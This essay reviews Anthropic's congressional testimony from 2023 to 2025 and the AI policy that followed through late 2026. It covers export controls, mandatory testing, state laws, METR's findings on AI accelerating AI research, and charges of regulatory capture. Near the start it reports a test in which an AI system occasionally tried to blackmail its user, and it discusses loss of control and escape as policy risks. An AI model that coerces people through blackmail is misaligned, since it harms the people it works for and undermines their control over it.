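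Clark called it "a fundamental opportunity and challenge". He said intelligence agencies needed to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research, and the government needed to work with American companies to study the risks at home. He then connected it to the blackmail test, saying you wouldn't want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you to design its own successor". This was a good use of the experiment, because a rare fault in an office assistant may harm one person, but a fault in a system that designs other systems could pass to its successors, with fewer people in a position to notice.

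Beall said the danger would start when an AI could build its own successors, which he called a "very clear red line." He placed this danger in the second race he described, the one toward superintelligence, meaning AI as far above people as people are above snails. Clark thought winning was necessary because someone would build powerful AI and it had better be a democracy. Beall also wanted to beat China commercially, but he warned that a country could win the race to superintelligence and still lose control of what it had built. He urged Congress to set up a classified program to measure that risk.

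Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, went further and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country's failure, including America's, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She had run out of time, so she requested answers for the record. Clark's written answers of September 10 cover only questions from Moulton and Stevens. If an accident in China could harm Americans, that is a reason to talk to Beijing as well as to stay ahead of it. Clark came closest to this idea when he told Moulton in writing that export controls would preserve America's "bargaining position" on international norms.

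The first danger Mahnken named in his *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) was the opposite mistake, slowing down out of fear. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. He also warned against leaving everything to the free market. Another of his worries was Chinese overconfidence. He said China's military treats war as a science with correct answers and might trust an AI that predicted victory, which could be a way "to not win a war but get into a war".

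Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be competing values and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances. Clark compared AI to cars, which people buy partly because of the airbags and seat belts. "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here," he said, adding that safer products would help American companies sell more. Johnson said he wanted to believe it. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" when Johnson asked him whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down.

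The car comparison works for faults that customers notice. A business won't pay for an assistant that makes things up or leaks its data. But a buyer has much less reason to pay for protection against an epidemic that would mostly harm other people, or against a failure that shows up only when a system starts designing its successor. Clark also changed what he meant by winning, from building powerful AI first in his opening statement to market share here. Later, when Representative Ro Khanna asked about mandatory testing, Clark seemed to describe a trade-off when he spoke of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

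### Reactions to the hearing

People who worry about advanced AI were mostly encouraged, and some were surprised. Wildeford, who rated the discussion highly, had expected a routine hearing about China. He singled out Moran for understanding what makes modern AI different from ordinary software, and thought Dunn's reply to Clark was perfect. He also identified three separate problems from the hearing: commercial competition, loss of control over superintelligence, and mass unemployment.

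Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who posts as thezvi, found some "excellent questions" but disliked most of the rest. He thought the talk of democracy against authoritarianism was circular, and that "winning" often meant market share, with no explanation of why that mattered. He also objected to Mahnken's description of China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. If that is right, he argued, the United States can't pull away by going faster, because China will follow at the new speed, and it would do better to make its inventions harder to copy. Supporters of export controls could accept that argument, but it weakens the case for speed.

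He was particularly frustrated with Clark, who he said was often helpful and then "constantly pulled back from the brink". He thought Clark should not have used safety testing to reassure Dunn. He also claimed, without offering evidence, that Anthropic knew the situation was worse than it let on. Clark's answers about jobs were a stronger example. Clark kept recommending better data, although Amodei had publicly predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Beall, not Clark, told the committee that people might become "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable".

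Mowshowitz agreed with Clark that safety and speed did not yet conflict much, though he expected real trade-offs later. He thought the hearing was far from where the conversation should have been in 2025, but called it "a start."

### Powerful AI by early 2027?

Clark gave the committee several versions of his forecast. In his opening statement, he said powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He told Representative Darin LaHood that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology to arrive" at the end of 2026. He gave Moulton a timeline of "single-digit years", and told Tokuda that a conversation about the effects on society would be needed in "3 or 4 years or so".

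The opening statement has the clearest date but is hard to prove wrong, because "could be buildable" is not a prediction that anyone will build it. The phrase also covers systems that a company has built but not released. Clark did not set a test for what would count as a major enough advance or as a country of geniuses.

The advance has happened, and much of the evidence concerns what Moran asked about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed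 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it.

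If the estimate is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not on the project, does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three for the total to double from two to four. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this increase. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

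This is an inference from a simple model, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company had told investors it might cross it imminently. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

So there is something like a country's worth of extra labor in at least one datacenter. Whether it consists of geniuses depends on the work. For METR's November 20 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The models kept improving quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, but did worse where the task called for judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations,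 but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly say which answers are correct.

Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for employees, even though the two models in the title lead its index of AI capabilities. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

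By early December 2026, Clark was right about the size of the advance and about genius-level work in fields where answers can be checked. No public evidence shows a system that can also choose what to work on and judge the results as well as a leading expert. His forecast window runs into early 2027, however, and the companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If powerful AI must be able to run research on its own, Clark's forecast would be months too early on that schedule.

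## What they asked Congress to do, and what came of it

Amodei wanted Congress to make AI companies pass safety tests before releasing a model. Clark asked Congress to give the government the ability to test models, but thought it was too soon to say whether testing should be compulsory.

| Subject | Amodei, July 2023 | Clark, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to finished models | Keep and strengthen controls on sales to China |
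| Testing | Mandatory tests during training and before release | More federal capacity to test, through CAISI |
| Science of testing | Fund research through NIST | Agree on standard national security tests, ideally within a year |
| Government use of AI | No request | Speed it up, especially in intelligence agencies |
| Power | No request | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 |

Amodei presented his three requests as parts of one plan. He argued that control of the supply chain would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict rules on its own companies, and that research on measurement would make those rules meaningful. He counted trained models as part of the supply chain because a thief can copy them, and therefore wanted companies like his own to meet strict cybersecurity standards. The tests would deal with national security first, but could also cover bias, privacy, child safety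 and a system's ability to escape control.

Clark gave different priorities when Moran asked him what the country most needed to do to win the race. He put power first, computing capacity second, and government capacity to set standards and check safety third, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on China.

### Mandatory testing

In 2023 Amodei wrote that the rigorous standards he proposed might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" because AI systems were so hard to control, and that this slowdown might be necessary. He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards.

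Two years later, Khanna asked Clark whether outside verification should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI, even if the outsider only checked a company against its own standards. Clark said it was "too early". He wanted the government and the companies to agree on tests first, ideally within a year, and then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. Waiting for agreed tests is a reasonable answer to a proposal for a national pass mark, but a weaker one to Khanna's most modest version, in which each company would supply its own tests.

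Almost exactly a year after that exchange, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modeled on those for aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The summary of Anthropic's framework of the same title describes a lighter outside check, in which developers would test their own models and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the results.

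In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, proposing a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training as well as releases. Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but a slowdown, which he had been willing to accept as a side effect in 2023, was now one of his aims.

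Amodei says these changes came about because the risks became clearer and politicians became more willing to listen. In his June essay he wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real problems. Anthropic settled on transparency rules that would require companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. He admitted that these were not enough, but said they had "felt like all that was possible". Then Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and he concluded that the risks had arrived.

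The dates fit the last part of this account. In January 2026 Amodei was still calling transparency legislation "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and by June he wanted the government to be able to stop a release. The account fits July 2023 less well. Testing was even less developed then, as he told the senators, yet he asked them both to mandate tests and to fund better ones. Immature tests therefore can't fully explain why Clark was more cautious two years later.

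Politics explains more of it. Amodei had spoken to a subcommittee whose leaders wanted to regulate AI companies. Clark faced a committee focused on beating China, in a Congress that was deciding whether to stop the states from regulating AI at all, so he may have asked for what he thought he could get.

Commercial interest could also have played a part, since mandatory tests might have delayed Anthropic's products in 2025. But it could equally explain why the company supported mandatory tests in 2026, when they would have delayed its competitors as well, so it does little to explain why the company changed its position.

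### State laws and a federal law

While the moratorium on state AI laws was still undecided, LaHood asked Clark whether there was a middle ground. Clark said there had to be a federal solution, and suggested a framework based on transparency and stronger safety and security at AI companies. He feared that without one, an accident would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation". Moulton worried that a moratorium would prevent Congress from learning from experiments in the states. Clark replied that a federal framework would be ideal, but that without one the country should keep the option of acting at the state level.

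These answers are consistent and amount to opposing a moratorium that offered no federal rules in return. Beall also preferred federal rules that override state ones. He compared AI to nuclear energy, where he thought a lax approach might have led to an accident, then to regulation so heavy that the country lost much of the benefit.

On July 1, 2025, six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. There is no evidence that Clark's testimony influenced the vote. He had spoken to House members, and many state officials were already campaigning against the measure.

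California, New York and Illinois then passed laws on frontier AI ahead of Congress, and Amodei says Anthropic supported each of them. The laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such audits are close to the outside verification Khanna had asked about.

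In Congress, the most ambitious attempt was a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have combined new federal duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's role, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

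That month, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only by passing legislation at least as strong as the company's own framework, and should leave subjects such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Johnson to postpone the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards. On September 29, the leading companies instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and "no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Blumenthal had called an earlier set of White House promises unenforceable, but federal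 policy still relied on promises more than three years after Amodei asked for mandatory tests.

The November 2026 elections may change this. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the incoming Congress have shown interest in stricter rules, but that the administration prefers light regulation and might veto a bill.

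### Chips for China

At first, the government did roughly what Amodei wanted on chips, tightening export controls in October 2023, less than three months after he testified. But it had imposed the original controls a year earlier, so policy was already moving toward tighter controls.

Clark argued that the whole competition with China "runs on compute", the processing power needed to train and run AI. Moolenaar raised the main objection to strict controls, that they might stop American technology from spreading around the world. In response, Clark proposed denying China direct access to chips while selling computing services elsewhere through secure American platforms. He also wanted more technical staff at the Commerce Department to design the rules and check compliance. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year.

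Within weeks, the administration moved in the opposite direction, agreeing in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. Clark objected in his written answers that September. The H20 has fast memory, which matters most for inference, the work of running a trained model. He cited an estimate that it was 20 percent better at inference than the H100, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China. At the hearing, Torres had already asked whether the original controls had limited processing power but neglected memory.

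Clark cited Chinese developers' statements that they were short of chips as evidence that the controls worked. DeepSeek's founder had acknowledged that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power to match American results. The company had also reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. This suggests that the controls slowed Chinese companies, though it doesn't show how long the effect will last. Mahnken supported the controls, but he expected Chinese technology to improve and thought controls alone would not be enough.

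In December 2025, days after Chhabra told senators that chips were the most important thing to control, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, was still pending in December 2026. Clark's main request on China had fared badly, although the administration shared his goal of winning the race.

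In his November essay, Amodei still asked the government to maintain export controls, but he also called for coordination with China on safety. He welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. In 2025, Beall had suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing, while Clark's recommendations at the hearing had not included diplomacy.

### Testing capacity, government use and power

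Amodei had proposed NIST as the agency to oversee testing, and in November 2023 the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute there. Of his requests, this one came closest to being met, but the timing doesn't show whether he influenced the decision. Anthropic signed a voluntary testing agreement with the institute in August 2024.

No law established the institute, so the next administration could easily rename it and change its emphasis. In September 2025 Clark asked Congress to authorize CAISI permanently. He also wanted it to have staff who understood both AI and national security, and access to classified computing systems. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but Congress had not passed it by December 2026.

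NIST's funding was also uncertain. Tokuda told the 2025 hearing that the agency faced losing up to a fifth of its workforce and more than $325 million. She asked Clark whether Congress should cut or increase support. Clark had just asked Congress to invest in federal testing, but his answer was strangely timid. He praised the agency's work on standards without choosing, and Tokuda said she would take that as opposition to massive cuts.

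Clark was much more specific about how the government could buy AI. In his written answers he complained that agencies had to seek new security approval for each version of a model, which left them months behind. He suggested approving whole families of models, letting agencies buy directly from AI companies, and giving AI services their own budget lines. He wanted every federal worker to have an AI assistant. Anthropic already did a good deal of business with the government, and all 18 intelligence agencies were using versions of Claude.

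Clark told Moulton that Anthropic prohibited some uses of its models outright and wanted people involved in high-risk decisions. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March.

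Clark had assumed that faster adoption and responsible use would go together. The dispute showed that his proposal gave Congress no way to decide who sets the limits when the government and its supplier disagree. Amodei's June essay partly addressed this gap by asking for accountability rules for autonomous weapons.

Clark was asking for 50 gigawatts for AI alone, roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States adds in a year. Torres told the hearing that the country had added a little over 50 gigawatts in 2024, compared with more than 400 in China. He pressed Clark on whether it was wise to end tax credits for clean energy, which he said accounted for 90 percent of new American capacity. Clark said the country should look at all options, but would not discuss particular sources. That July, Congress passed the budget bill, which cut short the credits for wind and solar power.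 Clark's target date is still ahead, so it is too soon to say whether the industry will get the 50 gigawatts.

He was also vague when Tokuda asked whether AI companies should pay for the infrastructure they rely on. Amodei gave a clearer answer in June 2026, when he wrote that AI companies should absorb any electricity price increases their datacenters cause, and that Anthropic had pledged to do so.

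### The charge of self-interest

Critics accuse Anthropic of asking for rules that serve its business, and they can point to much of Clark's testimony. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. Clark told Krishnamoorthi that every frontier company kept needing more chips than it had planned. Faster government adoption would bring customers, and new power plants would supply datacenters. He told Representative Zach Nunn that federal safety standards would also help American companies sell abroad. None of the recommendations in his opening statement would have required anything of Anthropic, although he favored a federal transparency framework when LaHood asked.

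Representative Ashley Hinson noted that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark replied that Anthropic's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on", but did not explain how it handled conflicts.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs. A large company with one family of models can spread them over billions of dollars in sales, but they would ruin the many small firms that adapt models for particular customers. Support from other leading companies adds to the suspicion. The four biggest AI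 labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the labs might simply want to "block new competitors".

Sacks also asked why a company that wants to slow down needs the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

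Safety advocates have attacked Anthropic from the other side. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The advocates called it weaker than the main bill under consideration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a license. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which is a very demanding standard for a danger that tests are supposed to catch early. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The advocates' complaint is more damaging than Sacks's because they compare the company's public position with the text it privately offered lawmakers.

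Anthropic has a good answer to the point about small firms. Its June framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A startup adapting a small model would be exempt. But some worry about competition remains, because a new company trying to catch up with the leaders would take on the full costs just as it became a serious rival. Exempting small models also raises a safety objection. VandeHei and Allen note that advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially open-weight ones.

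Amodei answered the question about permission by saying that a company can slow itself down but not its competitors. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in November. He also said Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports this second claim, since the company could have kept its government business by giving in.

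Amodei backed the November proposals by delaying training of Anthropic's next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pausing general releases of new frontier models until the company's safeguards against misuse improved. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

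These steps have disadvantages for Anthropic, but they don't establish its motives. Amodei says that responsible practices attract talented employees and sometimes customers, so safety can also benefit the company. And Anthropic has chosen to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, while asking Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference from a company that fears falling behind if it acts alone. Much of the slowdown Amodei wants therefore depends on a law that Congress has not passed.
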